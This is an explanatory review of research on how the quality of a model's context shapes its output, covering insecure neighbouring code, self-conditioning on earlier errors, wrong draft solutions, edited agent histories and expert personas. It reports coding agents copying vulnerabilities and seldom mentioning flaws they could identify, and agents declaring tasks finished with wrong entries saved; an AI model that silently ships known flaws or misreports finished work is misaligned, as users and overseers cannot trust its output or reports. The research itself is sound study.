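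One set of tasks includes a baseline with no neighbouring applications. Agents had to write a small web application in a folder next to up to five finished ones, which the new application didn't use. The 96 tasks covered 24 applications in each of four programming frameworks. The researchers tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3, with three attempts per task. Insecure neighbours lowered the score by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with no neighbours, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4 points. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most sensitive, with a gap of 12.5 points between secure and insecure neighbours.

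These effects are small, and each agent wrote only 288 programs per condition, so a drop of two to five points in one agent could be chance. The stronger evidence is that all three agents' results moved in the expected direction in both comparisons. When agents were prompted to follow the existing style, going from one neighbour to five also increased both the harm and the benefit.

The other tasks produced much larger differences. Sun and colleagues chose 20 past memory-safety bugs in five open-source C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. Such bugs let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. They removed the code around each bug and described what the missing code should do, without mentioning security. They then edited similar code elsewhere in the project to either include or omit the relevant safety check.

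In OpenSC, a smart-card library, the agent had to build a file path, and another file contained similar logic. In the runs the paper prints, GPT-5.6 Sol read that file in both versions but wrote a safety check only in the version where the file had one.

The tests on these tasks added two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to the other three. All five did worse when the related code was insecure, by 25 to 49 percentage points and by 35.4 on average. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91% to 42%. Memorization of the public source code can't explain the gap, since both versions used the same task from the same project.

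The 35-point gap applies to bugs with a close parallel elsewhere in the code, because the test cases were selected for that. Of 804 bugs confined to one function, 253 had sufficiently similar code elsewhere, and the final 20 came from a manual review of about 50 of those. No baseline omitted the related code, so the gap combines the harm and the help that such code can provide. The only check that the programs worked was that the project compiled.

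In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured the harm from insecure context and the help from security-related context separately, using 145 tasks based on publicly recorded vulnerabilities in 51 projects. They selected the context themselves instead of letting an agent explore. Adding one insecure example raised the share of programs that passed the tests but remained exploitable by 6.3 percentage points. Withholding the code that enforced the project's security rules lowered the share of secure programs by up to 8.1 points.

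Secure code in the context helps partly by giving the model information. One task was to read the dimensions of a GIF image without crashing if the width was zero. GPT-5.4 failed in every run with four contexts that lacked a check for zero width, and succeeded in every run when the context included such a check from the reader for another image format. The check may have helped only by showing that the width could be zero.

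### Instructions to be careful

Sun and colleagues tried three additions to the prompt. An instruction to follow the repository's structure and style made agents more sensitive to related code. In the C and C++ projects, it widened the gap between secure and insecure versions to between 39 and 55 points. A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code and a general reminder to follow good security practice each narrowed the gap for every agent, but gaps of 11 to 32 points remained.

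The reminder still raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 42% to 68% when the related code was insecure, and from 91% to 100% when it was secure. It also substantially improved the web applications that agents wrote without any neighbouring code. A request for correct code had little effect on Codex, so post-training seems to have made such requests more useful, though still not enough on their own.

In the web tasks, the warning reduced both the harm from insecure neighbouring code and the benefit from secure neighbouring code, compared with the instruction to follow existing style. The researchers infer that caution makes agents rely less on existing code in general, rather than filter out the insecure parts.

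### Following conventions or writing worse code

An agent that copies the surrounding code may be doing what a good colleague would do. Maintainers want consistent code, and existing code is often the best guide to how a project works. A missing check can even be deliberate, because another part of the program has already validated the input. On this view, the agent is as skilled as before but has followed a convention that turned out to be bad.

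The gap between secure and insecure versions doesn't show whether bad code makes an agent worse in general, because an agent that only follows conventions would produce the same gap. A better test is whether bad code makes an agent worse at things the code doesn't demonstrate. Sun and colleagues tested this by giving agents insecure neighbours whose types of vulnerability could not occur in the new application. These neighbours had only small and inconsistent effects, even when the prompt told agents to follow the existing style. In a further test, introducing one type of vulnerability into the neighbours had little effect on other types in the agents' code.

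Author inference predicts that mistakes will spread to other types of flaw, so this comparison favours copying. However, the main effect in the web tasks was so small that a weak spread could have gone undetected.

General untidiness doesn't seem to reduce correctness either. For *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) made a clean and a messy version of each of six repositories, keeping the behavior identical. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed 91.3% of the hidden tests in the clean versions and 92.1% in the messy ones. On clean code, it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells the tool used to define "clean" here, so the null result on correctness goes against their employer's interest. They didn't report whether the agent itself wrote messier code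 in the messy repositories, an effect Levén and colleagues found in human programmers.

The agents' behavior is therefore better described as following convention than as a general loss of quality, but convention is a weak excuse for the result. The maintainers of the C and C++ projects had fixed each of the 20 bugs, so they evidently didn't consider the missing check a convention worth keeping. Agents also reproduced the flaws after the user had warned them not to copy bugs, which told them to put avoiding bugs ahead of matching the existing code. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the insecure example did harm even when the context also contained the project's safeguard, so following the project's conventions didn't require the unsafe choice.

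Sun and colleagues asked agents whether vulnerable programs they had written for the C and C++ tasks contained any bugs. On average, the agents identified the specific vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. When the researchers asked them in a separate copy of the conversation why they had written the code that way, the agents cited similar vulnerable code in 76.5% of cases. Such explanations are weak evidence on their own, since a model can produce a plausible reason afterwards, but they agree with what happened when the researchers changed the related code.

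Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the vulnerability in its final message for 11.8% of its vulnerable programs, Claude Opus 5 did so for 5.9%, and the other three models never did. A programmer who knowingly kept an unsafe pattern for consistency would normally tell someone. Recognising a flaw when asked to look for it doesn't prove that an agent noticed it while writing, so the models may have left the flaws unmentioned because they didn't check for them, rather than because they chose to put consistency first. Either way, a separate review after the code is written should catch many of these flaws.

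### Whether the damage accumulates

Sun and colleagues worry that each vulnerable contribution could become a model for the next, but they tested only single contributions. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) followed agents through successive changes and found that agents succeeded less often when building on their own earlier work than on developers' code. The drop grew with each inherited change. In 68% of 1,996 later tasks, the agent started from code that already failed earlier tests. When their earlier code still passed those tests, agents did as well with it as with developers' code.

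Testing each change before accepting it should therefore prevent much of the ordinary decline. It offers less protection against vulnerabilities, because vulnerable code can pass every functional test and remain in the repository for the next agent to copy.

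## Errors in the conversation and in the model's own earlier work

A model's answers become part of its context. If a model matches the quality of its context, an early mistake should make later ones more likely, and a long conversation could deteriorate even if the user makes no errors.

### Self-conditioning

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. Models received a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In every turn, the user named one word, and the model added that word's number to a running total and replied with the result. If "bread" was worth 40 and "chair" −15, the correct replies to "bread" and then "chair" were 40 and 25. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

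All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. A model that gets 99% of turns right, with independent errors, has an even chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. However, Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba and the best performer in this test, fell below an even chance within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, so a constant error rate doesn't explain the failures.

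That decline could come from the conversation's length or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong. If accuracy falls at turn 100 even with an error-free history, the loss must come from length. The conversation is equally long at every error rate, so any further loss at higher rates must come from the errors. They scored each turn regardless of whether the previous total was right, so an old mistake didn't automatically make the next answer wrong.

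Both causes lowered accuracy. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with an error-free history, and it fell further as the share of wrong replies in the history rose. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning. Larger models reduced only the effect of length. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but they still got worse as the error rate rose.

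The paper reports that self-conditioning increases with model size. As with the buggy prompts for Codex, this may be only because larger models have more accuracy to lose, so it is safer to conclude that larger size doesn't protect a model from the effect.

Simple copying explains this result poorly, because the correct total changes every turn and repeating an old one doesn't help. The author mixture fits better, because a transcript full of wrong sums looks like the work of someone who is bad at sums. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that the model drifts towards an error-prone personality.

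### What thinking changes

The researchers then repeated the test on Qwen3 models with thinking switched on. Reinforcement learning has trained these models to reason at length before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level as the error rate rose, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

If post-training changed quality matching only by making a model more likely to assume a careful author at the start, errors would still reduce its accuracy, but later. Accuracy that holds through about a hundred wrong answers therefore suggests that the inferred author no longer affects the output. Ordinary post-training isn't enough to produce this, since the large models that did self-condition were post-trained too.

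Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may direct a model towards solving the task and away from continuing the text. Alternatively, the benefit may come from the set-up, which deleted the model's reasoning from earlier turns and left only the answers. The reasoning the models wrote never referred back to those answers.

Google's Gemma 3 models, which are ordinary models, still got worse with more errors in their history even when asked to reason step by step. That result is harder to interpret because the researchers had to write artificial reasoning for every past turn. Without it, the models stopped reasoning. It is unclear how much of the protection comes from thinking, from the training behind it, or from removing old reasoning. The evidence for complete protection comes from only one family of models on one artificial task.

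Of two simpler remedies, deleting all but the most recent turns worked much better than prompting models to recheck their previous total before each answer. With rechecking, Gemma 3 improved at first, but the extra text used up its context and it collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. Deleting old turns suits this task unusually well, because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past.

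Evidence from realistic tasks is more limited. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated agent failures and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 48% of the failures on simulated household tasks, 33% of those on online shopping and 20% of those on general research questions. However, an agent may also repeat a failed action because it can't find a better one, in which case its earlier mistakes aren't causing the later ones.

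### Wrong drafts in front of reasoning models

Thinking protects a model much less when the mistake is a wrong solution to the problem it is solving. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 reasoning models with one or two incorrect draft solutions in the prompt. The models had to check each draft step by step, declare it correct or incorrect, and then give their own solution. The baseline prompt contained only the problem.

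The table shows some of the results for AIME25, a set of problems from a 2025 American school mathematics competition. The last two columns come from variants of the one-draft prompt.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Wrong draft, labelled as wrong | Wrong draft, no instruction to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4% | 61.5% | 71.4% | 62.5% |
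| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 34.1% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 46.9% | 34.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 17.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.7% | 20.2% | 30.8% | 19.2% |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, lost almost two-thirds of its accuracy, while GPT-5 lost less than a tenth. Stronger models were generally more robust, but size alone did not reliably predict robustness. The larger GPT-OSS model lost far less than the smaller one, but the two Qwen3 models lost about the same number of points.

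These figures come from problems that the researchers chose for their difficulty. For each test, they picked the three best open-weight models and kept only problems that those models solved at least twice and failed at least twice. Only 13 of the 30 AIME25 problems qualified. GPT-5 answered each problem 16 times, so its drop amounts to 12 answers out of 208. On other competitions, one wrong draft lowered its score by 6 points on one set of 21 problems and made almost no difference on two other sets.

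The losses of the open-weight models are much better established. On 569 general-knowledge questions, one wrong draft lowered the scores of all eight models by between 23 and 36 points. Because of the selection, it is unclear how much a wrong draft hurts on problems that a model would normally get right.

Some of the loss also comes from behavior that is reasonable in general. Correct drafts generally raised accuracy, often by a lot, so a model that can't tell whether a draft is right should give it some weight, even though this lowers its accuracy in a test where every draft is wrong. The drafts were plausible because they came from the strongest open-weight models, and every draft GPT-OSS-20B received came from a model that had outscored it.

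Cheng and colleagues also tested drafts labelled as wrong. The prompt stated several times that the draft's final answer was incorrect and told the model not to copy it. With this label, the Nemotron and Qwen3 models recovered much of the accuracy they had lost on AIME25. GPT-OSS-20B recovered none, and GPT-OSS-120B did worse than without the label. On the general-knowledge questions, five of the six models tested scored higher with a labelled wrong draft than with no draft. Those questions are multiple choice, so the label may have helped by ruling out an option.

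### How a rejected draft still shapes the answer

To see how the drafts influenced the models, the researchers used the Game of 24, a puzzle where the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. Each attempt can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations at the forks. The tree edit distance between two attempts is the smallest number of single-element insertions, deletions or relabelings needed to turn one tree into the other.

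For example, a model might be asked to make 24 from the numbers 1, 4, 7 and 8, with the failed draft (8 + 4) × (7 − 1), which makes 72, in its context. The solution (8 − 4) × (7 − 1) changes only a plus to a minus, while (7 − 4) × 8 × 1 has a different structure and is further from the draft. A small distance shows that the model worked from the draft, which is not a fault in itself, since both solutions are correct.

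In every model, answers written after a wrong draft were more similar to that draft than answers written without it. This held when the prompt labelled the draft as wrong, and when Cheng and colleagues removed a line that allowed the model to reuse sound ideas. The models were therefore copying the draft's method, which a comparison of final answers would not show.

A draft can lower a model's accuracy even when the model has correctly rejected it. In the runs where GPT-OSS-20B correctly declared the draft incorrect, Cheng and colleagues found that it answered 25.0% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, compared with 44.8% on the same questions without a draft. Nemotron-7B did better after rejecting the draft than without one, at 56.5% against 50.8%. Because this comparison includes only runs where the checking succeeded, it should favour the models, which makes the loss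 in GPT-OSS-20B more striking. The loss after a correct rejection also bears on whether such failures count as misalignment.

Because of this effect, the common practice of having a model repeatedly revise its own answer can make the answer worse. When GPT-OSS-20B received its previous answer as a draft, its accuracy declined with each round. Sampling separate answers and taking the most common one steadily improved accuracy.

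The researchers tried to fix this problem by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on examples in which a model finds the error in a draft and then solves the question from scratch, mixed with examples in which the model accepts a correct draft. With a wrong draft, accuracy rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on the 2024 competition problems but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on those from 2025. The trained model also made noticeably worse use of correct drafts.

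Another remedy was to have the model write a plan without seeing the draft, then keep only the parts of the draft that fit the plan. This often brought accuracy close to the level without a draft, but took at least twice as much compute. When it does no better than having no draft, leaving the draft out is simpler.

### Reconciling the two results

Both papers tested Qwen3 with thinking switched on, so a difference in models can't explain why thinking worked in one and not in the other. A long history of wrong totals did not harm these models' performance, but a single wrong draft lowered Qwen3-32B's score on AIME25 by 24 points.

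The most likely reason is that the errors play different roles. A wrong total from turn 40 can be a sign that the transcript is unreliable, but it doesn't offer an answer to the current question. A wrong draft offers both an answer and a method to follow. On this reading, thinking makes a careless history less likely to lead to a careless next answer, but models can still adopt a specific wrong idea. A direct test would give reasoning models wrong solutions to *different* problems, as the Codex experiment did with buggy code, but neither paper did this.

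The prompts also differed in how much attention they drew to the errors. The reasoning in the running-sum task ignored the old answers, whereas Cheng and colleagues instructed the model to go through the draft. This instruction caused most of GPT-OSS-20B's drop on AIME25. Given a wrong draft, the model scored 18.8% with the instruction and 46.6% without it, and the latter was only 5 points below its score with no draft. Removing the instruction barely helped the Qwen3 and Nemotron models, however, so the instruction can't explain the effect in general.

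Difficulty probably contributes as well. A thinking model can reliably redo an addition, so it doesn't need earlier work. On a competition problem that it often fails, its own reasoning is less likely to override a confident draft.

### Errors from the user and from the assistant

Mistakes in ordinary conversations are usually simpler. For example, the user suggests a wrong answer, or the assistant has already given one. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) compared these two cases. In the user version, the question ends with "I think the correct answer is", followed by a wrong answer. In the assistant version, the assistant answers wrongly and the user asks the same question again without comment, once or several times.

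For 43 problems about geometric shapes, the researchers used each model's most common wrong answer as the error, or a random number if the model never got the problem wrong.

| Model | No error | Assistant gave the wrong answer twice | User suggested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 41.3% |

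The paper summarises these losses as 37% for assistant errors and 39% for user errors. These are relative falls averaged across the models, and the average falls in percentage points are about 20 and 22. The models varied widely, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 5 points to errors attributed to the assistant. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model limited here to 2,048 thinking tokens, lost 27 points to a wrong answer given without working. This supports the view that errors about the current question are the kind that thinking doesn't correct, although a higher token limit might have helped.

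Coding accuracy fell by a similar amount, by 36% on average when the wrong program appeared as the assistant's answer in five earlier turns and by 45% when the user suggested it. Nam and colleagues gave each model 50 problems that it had failed at its first attempt, so the figures don't show the effect on problems that a model usually solves, and they can't be used to compare models. The test does resemble a situation familiar to programmers, who have to decide whether to continue a conversation in which the assistant has failed or start a new one, and starting a new one was clearly better in this test.

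Repetition made things worse. The researchers gave three small open-weight models between one and five wrong assistant answers on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with these average scores:

| Wrong answers from the assistant | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 41.2% | 65.1% |
| One | 48.1% | 24.2% | 58.8% |
| Two | 44.5% | 21.8% | 55.4% |
| Three | 41.4% | 18.8% | 52.3% |
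| Five | 37.8% | 15.7% | 49.3% |

The first wrong answer did 40% to 67% as much damage as five did. Author inference predicts a curve of this shape, but other results point to copying. Using science questions with four options, Nam and colleagues measured how often a model's wrong answers matched the wrong answer in the context. Chance would produce a match one time in three. After ten repetitions, the share was between 75% and 99% in all seven models tested, even though the researchers had picked the wrong option at random.

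Correct material influences a model in the same way. After Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw the same working program presented five times as its own earlier answer, it used that program's approach in all 50 attempts on three of five problems. One of those programs was a crude lookup table that listed every possible input. Correct context can thus keep a model on a mediocre method when it would otherwise have found a better one.

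Nam and colleagues also report that in GPT-4.1, and in most of the small models after many repetitions, a model's initial ability on a problem correlates only weakly with how well it withstands errors. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.74, so these models mostly still solved the problems that they could reliably solve at first.

### Training with synthetic errors

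In the same paper, the researchers tried to remedy this by using reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers and inserting wrong answers into the context of the training questions. Compared with the same training without inserted errors, this raised accuracy by 43% when the context contained assistant errors and by 60% when it contained user errors, averaged over three small models and six benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were not used in training.

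The gains were largest where standard training did badly. When the user made a wrong suggestion, Qwen2.5-3B scored 71.6% on school science questions before any training, 14.4% after standard training and 91.5% after training with errors, which equals its score with no error in the context. Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three models, improved greatly on social reasoning, but its average on the science and general-knowledge benchmarks fell slightly.

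After this training, Gemma-2-2B scored 33.8% on graduate-level science questions with three wrong answers in its context, but only 14.1% with a clean context. A model that ignored the wrong answers would score about the same in both cases. Gemma may instead have learned to avoid whatever answer the context suggests, which helps when every suggestion is wrong but would hurt when some are right. This risk is real, since the fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B lost some of its ability to use correct drafts.

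The training also did little to help models correct their own mistakes. When models tried the same question three times in a row and could see their earlier answers, those trained with errors did about as well in most cases as those trained without them. Nam and colleagues point out that robustness to a bad context only restores an ability the model already has, while correcting its own error may require one it lacks.

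### When the history is clean but the world isn't

So far, the evidence seems to favour removing errors from the context wherever possible. Software that manages agents often does something like this when it shortens a long history or repairs a failed step. But an agent's mistakes can also affect files and databases outside the conversation, and deleting the mistakes from the context doesn't undo those effects.

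Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this by editing the record and the world separately. In one benchmark, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right entry for each square and saving it. The researchers took 319 unfinished tasks in which an agent had saved a wrong entry, froze each one, and handed it to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 to continue. The wrong entry stayed in the grid every time, and only the history varied:

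- **Unedited:** the history showed the wrong entry as it had happened.
- **Falsely clean:** the history showed the agent saving the correct entry.
- **Truthful note:** the history was unedited, but a message at the end identified the mistake and gave the correct entry.
- **Neutral note:** a message of the same length at the end contained no useful information.

The score, called recovery, is the share of the next two or three unfinished squares that held the right entry at the end. A square with a wrong entry counts as unfinished. Recovery was 50% with the unedited history and 51% with the neutral note. The truthful note raised it to 66%, and the falsely clean history lowered it to 44%.

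Both the note and the clean history contained the correct entry, so a model that only copied what it saw should have gained from either. The clean history did harm, probably because it described the square as done, which gave the model no reason to go back to it. That explains at most part of the loss, since most of it fell on other squares, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that. Quality matching would predict a small gain on the other squares from a history with one mistake fewer. Any such gain was too small to offset the harm, though one corrected step in a history of nearly 400 messages is a weak test of that prediction.

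The comparison between the note and the clean history doesn't isolate the effect of correct information, because the note also came last, appeared to come from the user and said that work remained, while the false entry sat in the middle of the agent's own actions. Most of the note's benefit came from the answer it supplied. In a separate experiment, a message with only the correct entry produced more than two-thirds of the full note's gain, and a message that flagged the error without correcting it had no clear effect. There is therefore no reason to expect the 15-point improvement when a system doesn't know the right answer.

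In a second benchmark, AppWorld, agents complete everyday tasks by writing code that operates simulated apps. The researchers stopped an agent just after it had changed a database, then independently varied whether the change was really in the database and whether the history reported success or failure. The table shows the share of whole tasks that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 went on to complete.

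| The history reports | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

True reports of success helped the agent, while false ones hurt it. False reports of failure led the agent to repeat work it had already done. When that work had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added a duplicate in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success. Truth was not the only difference between the two messages, because only the failure message included an explicit statement that no data had changed. The same pattern was clear in six of the eight models tested.

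Such mismatches also occur when no experimenter creates them. In the runs that supplied the grid tasks, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished, but in 393 of them the grid held a wrong entry that the agent's own history recorded as saved.

Removing an error from the context takes away a bad example, which the earlier experiments show is worth doing, but it also takes away information about the state of the work. The model doesn't need that information in the running-sum task, where the latest total is enough, or after a failed draft of a mathematics problem, where it can start again from the same problem. But an agent that has saved a wrong entry or partly changed a database needs a record of it. Deleting that record is safe if the system also undoes the change. Otherwise, the history should keep the mistake and state the correct value beside it, if known.

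## Whether expert personas improve accuracy

Adding an expert persona takes less work than cleaning up a context. The persona can be as short as "You are an expert in biology" or as long as a paragraph about the expert's training and habits. Developers usually put it in the system prompt, while users put it in their own message, before or after the question.

An expert persona might improve accuracy because a language model learns to predict text by many types of authors. Naming one type should lead the model to give more weight to what such an author would write next. The label adds no facts, so it can only help if the model could already give a better answer than its usual one.

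How much an expert persona can help depends on what the model already expects. In the example with careful and careless programmers, suppose a persona line is five times as likely to come before careful code as before careless code, which makes it almost as strong evidence as three clean functions. If a base model starts with even odds, the line raises the probability of a careful author to 83% and lowers the forecast bug rate from 30% to 17%. But if post-training has already raised that probability to 99%, the line lowers the forecast only from 10.4% to 10.1%. The factor of five is probably an overestimate, since good programmers seldom describe their skill at the top of a file.

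### Early gains and their causes

In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write a new expert description for each instruction and then answer the instruction in that role. On a sample of 500 instructions, GPT-4 rated the expert answer better in 48.5% of cases and the ordinary answer better in 23%.

This result measures preference, not accuracy, because GPT-4 judged the answers without an answer key. The expert answers were also longer, at 138 words on average compared with 108, and model judges tend to favor longer answers. Besides assigning an identity, the descriptions suggested what to cover. When the task was to describe the structure of an atom, the description mentioned electromagnetic and nuclear forces, and the expert answer then covered those forces, which the ordinary answer had left out.

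In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) measured how expert prompts affect accuracy. They gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, 750 reasoning questions hand-checked for errors. Expert prompts raised accuracy by an average of 1%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). With 4,500 answers in each condition, a true average gain of more than about three points is unlikely.

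Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reported the largest early gains in accuracy in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, which tested ChatGPT on 12 reasoning benchmarks. Their first message gave the model a role, such as an excellent math teacher. They sampled several replies in which the model accepted the role, chose the one they found most immersive, and placed the first message and that reply before every question.

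Accuracy rose on 10 of the 12 benchmarks. The average gain was 41 percentage points on three of the 12 and 3 points on the other nine. Those three were puzzles, such as joining the last letters of four names, that ChatGPT normally answered with little or no reasoning. When given the role of a teacher, it worked through the names one at a time. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question, with no role, also produced large gains on all three puzzles. Accuracy was higher with this phrase than with the role on two of them, but lower on the letter puzzle (53.2% compared with 84.2%). Kong and colleagues describe the role as an implicit trigger for step-by-step reasoning.

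That explanation accounts for less of the gain on mathematics, where ChatGPT already showed its reasoning without a role. On AQuA, a set of 254 algebra problems, ChatGPT scored 63.8% with the math teacher role and 53.9% with the step-by-step instruction. The researchers also tried other roles on AQuA and on SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems.

| Role | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 75.3% |
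| Math teacher | 63.8% | 83.8% |
| Mathematician | 60.2% | 82.3% |
| Police officer | 59.8% | 82.3% |
| Farmer | 59.8% | 82.2% |
| Doctor | 56.3% | 74.4% |
| Writer | 55.5% | 82.0% |
| Careless student | 51.6% | 68.7% |
| Math beginner | 45.3% | 72.9% |

The model solved one fewer AQuA problem as a farmer than as a mathematician. The farmer and police officer roles achieved about 60% of the math teacher role's gain on AQuA and about 80% on SVAMP, so most of the improvement didn't depend on mathematical expertise. The two bad student roles did worse than no role, but their prompts explicitly described them as making mistakes, which is close to an instruction to fail.

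The wording of the role also affected accuracy. When a single line made ChatGPT a math teacher, it scored 57.1% on AQuA, solving only nine more problems than with no role. The rest of the gain came from praise for the teacher, a role for the user, and the model's own reply. To test whether the extra length was responsible, Kong and colleagues used the letter puzzle and replaced the model's reply with generic offers of help. Accuracy was 60.8% with no reply, between 69.4% and 75.6% with generic ones, and 84.2% with the original. The longest reply did not produce the highest accuracy, so length alone doesn't explain the gain. However, the original reply also restated the task, so its advantage over the generic ones may come from the repeated instruction rather than from a deeper commitment to the role.

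In *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) tested personas on Vicuna-13B, a small open-weight model. They used the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects from law to physics. Each prompt ended by asking which answer the model would choose if it were a certain person. The researchers took the most probable letter as the answer, so the model could not write out any reasoning first. The prompts were about equally long.

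Expert personas matched to the subject of the question scored highest, followed by experts in related subjects and then by experts in unrelated ones, so the choice of expert made a difference in this model. But the baseline was a set of "neutral" personas, such as "average student", rather than a prompt without a persona. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a matching expert persona beats asking the question without one.

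### Comparisons with no persona

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) made that comparison for 162 roles in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. Of these roles, 112 were occupations and most of the rest were personal relationships, such as "mother". Models from four families answered 2,410 MMLU questions in 26 subjects, once with no role and again with each role in several wordings, such as "You are a lawyer" and "You are talking to a lawyer".

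None of the 162 roles significantly improved accuracy over a prompt with no role. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy. The results were similar across model families and sizes, though more roles lowered accuracy for Llama-3-70B than for other models, and none had a significant effect on two Qwen2.5 models.

Matching the role to the subject helped very little. Models did better on law questions when given the role of a lawyer than that of a doctor, but the average advantage of a matching role was 0.4 percentage points, or one more correct answer in 250. The effect is in the same direction as Salewski's result, and the study estimates its size for newer models. The study used bare role names and multiple-choice questions, so it provides little evidence about detailed personas or longer answers.

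In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found that more detailed personas did somewhat better. They tested nine open-weight models on 21,575 questions from 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Some expert personas, such as "an expert in biology", stayed the same for every question in a task. For others, they used a separate model to generate a suitable expert for each question at one of three levels, from broad ("history") to niche ("Minoan civilization").

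Depending on the model and the kind of expert, expert personas improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks. Llama-3.1-70B did best. Moderately specialized personas improved its accuracy on 37% of tasks and significantly reduced it on none. The worst result was for Gemma-2-27B with niche personas, which reduced its accuracy on 22% of tasks and improved it on 11%.

Across all models, experts written for the individual question significantly improved accuracy, while fixed experts did not. The specialized personas may have helped because they contained hints about the problem. For example, a model has to identify that a problem is about the ceiling function, which rounds numbers up, before it can name an expert in that function, and the persona then includes that hint. The generated comments that helped code models fix bugs may also have contained hints, because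 their author had seen the corrected line.

The same models were surprisingly sensitive to details irrelevant to the task, so only part of a persona's effect comes from the expertise it mentions. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave them one of twelve names or one of six favorite colors, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. Their measure takes the worst name or color for each task, so it overstates the effect of a typical irrelevant detail. The average effect was still significantly negative, and larger models were no more robust.

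### Choosing the persona afterwards

Zheng and colleagues calculated that picking the best of the 162 roles for each question would raise accuracy well above the score without a role. They treat this as an upper bound, because the choice requires knowing the correct answers.

Picking the best role for each question can inflate a score. If a model guesses at random on questions with four options, its true accuracy is 25% in any role. But if ten roles guess independently, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%, so picking the best role for each question would raise the score to 94%. Real roles agree on most questions, which makes the inflation smaller, but it remains where the model's answer is uncertain.

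Choosing one role for a whole benchmark causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose 20 roles each have a true accuracy of 60% on a test as long as AQuA. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. The highest score will average about 66% if the roles' errors are independent, but the role that earned it will score about 60% on new questions.

The remedy is to choose the role using one set of questions and test it on another. When Zheng and colleagues did this, the gain nearly disappeared. They tried the role that did best on the training questions, the role whose description was most similar to the question, and classifiers trained to predict a good role. Most of these strategies did only slightly better than picking a role at random, and for Qwen they did worse.

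*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) has this weakness. It reports gains of up to 44 percentage points across 20 models and seven benchmarks, but its main tables show only the best combination of role and position for each model and benchmark, chosen on the same questions used to calculate the score.

The best persona prompt beat the better of two baselines, one with "Let's think step by step" and one without, in about two-thirds of cases. For most of the models, the researchers had tried six persona prompts, using two roles in three positions. If all eight prompts were equally good and their scores varied independently, a persona prompt would come first three-quarters of the time. The scores of similar prompts tend to rise and fall together, which lowers that figure, but a win rate of two-thirds is still weak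 evidence of a benefit.

Scoring errors are another likely cause of the 44-point gain. Gemma3-12B scored 23.2% on AQuA when told to think step by step and 67.3% when given an expert role. AQuA questions have five options, so 23.2% is close to guessing, yet a Llama model a quarter of the size scored 51.6% with the same step-by-step instruction. Gemma3 probably solved many of the problems but wrote its answers in a form that the scoring program misread. With the same program, Gemma2-9B scored 3.9% in the role of a poet, far below the 20% expected from guessing.

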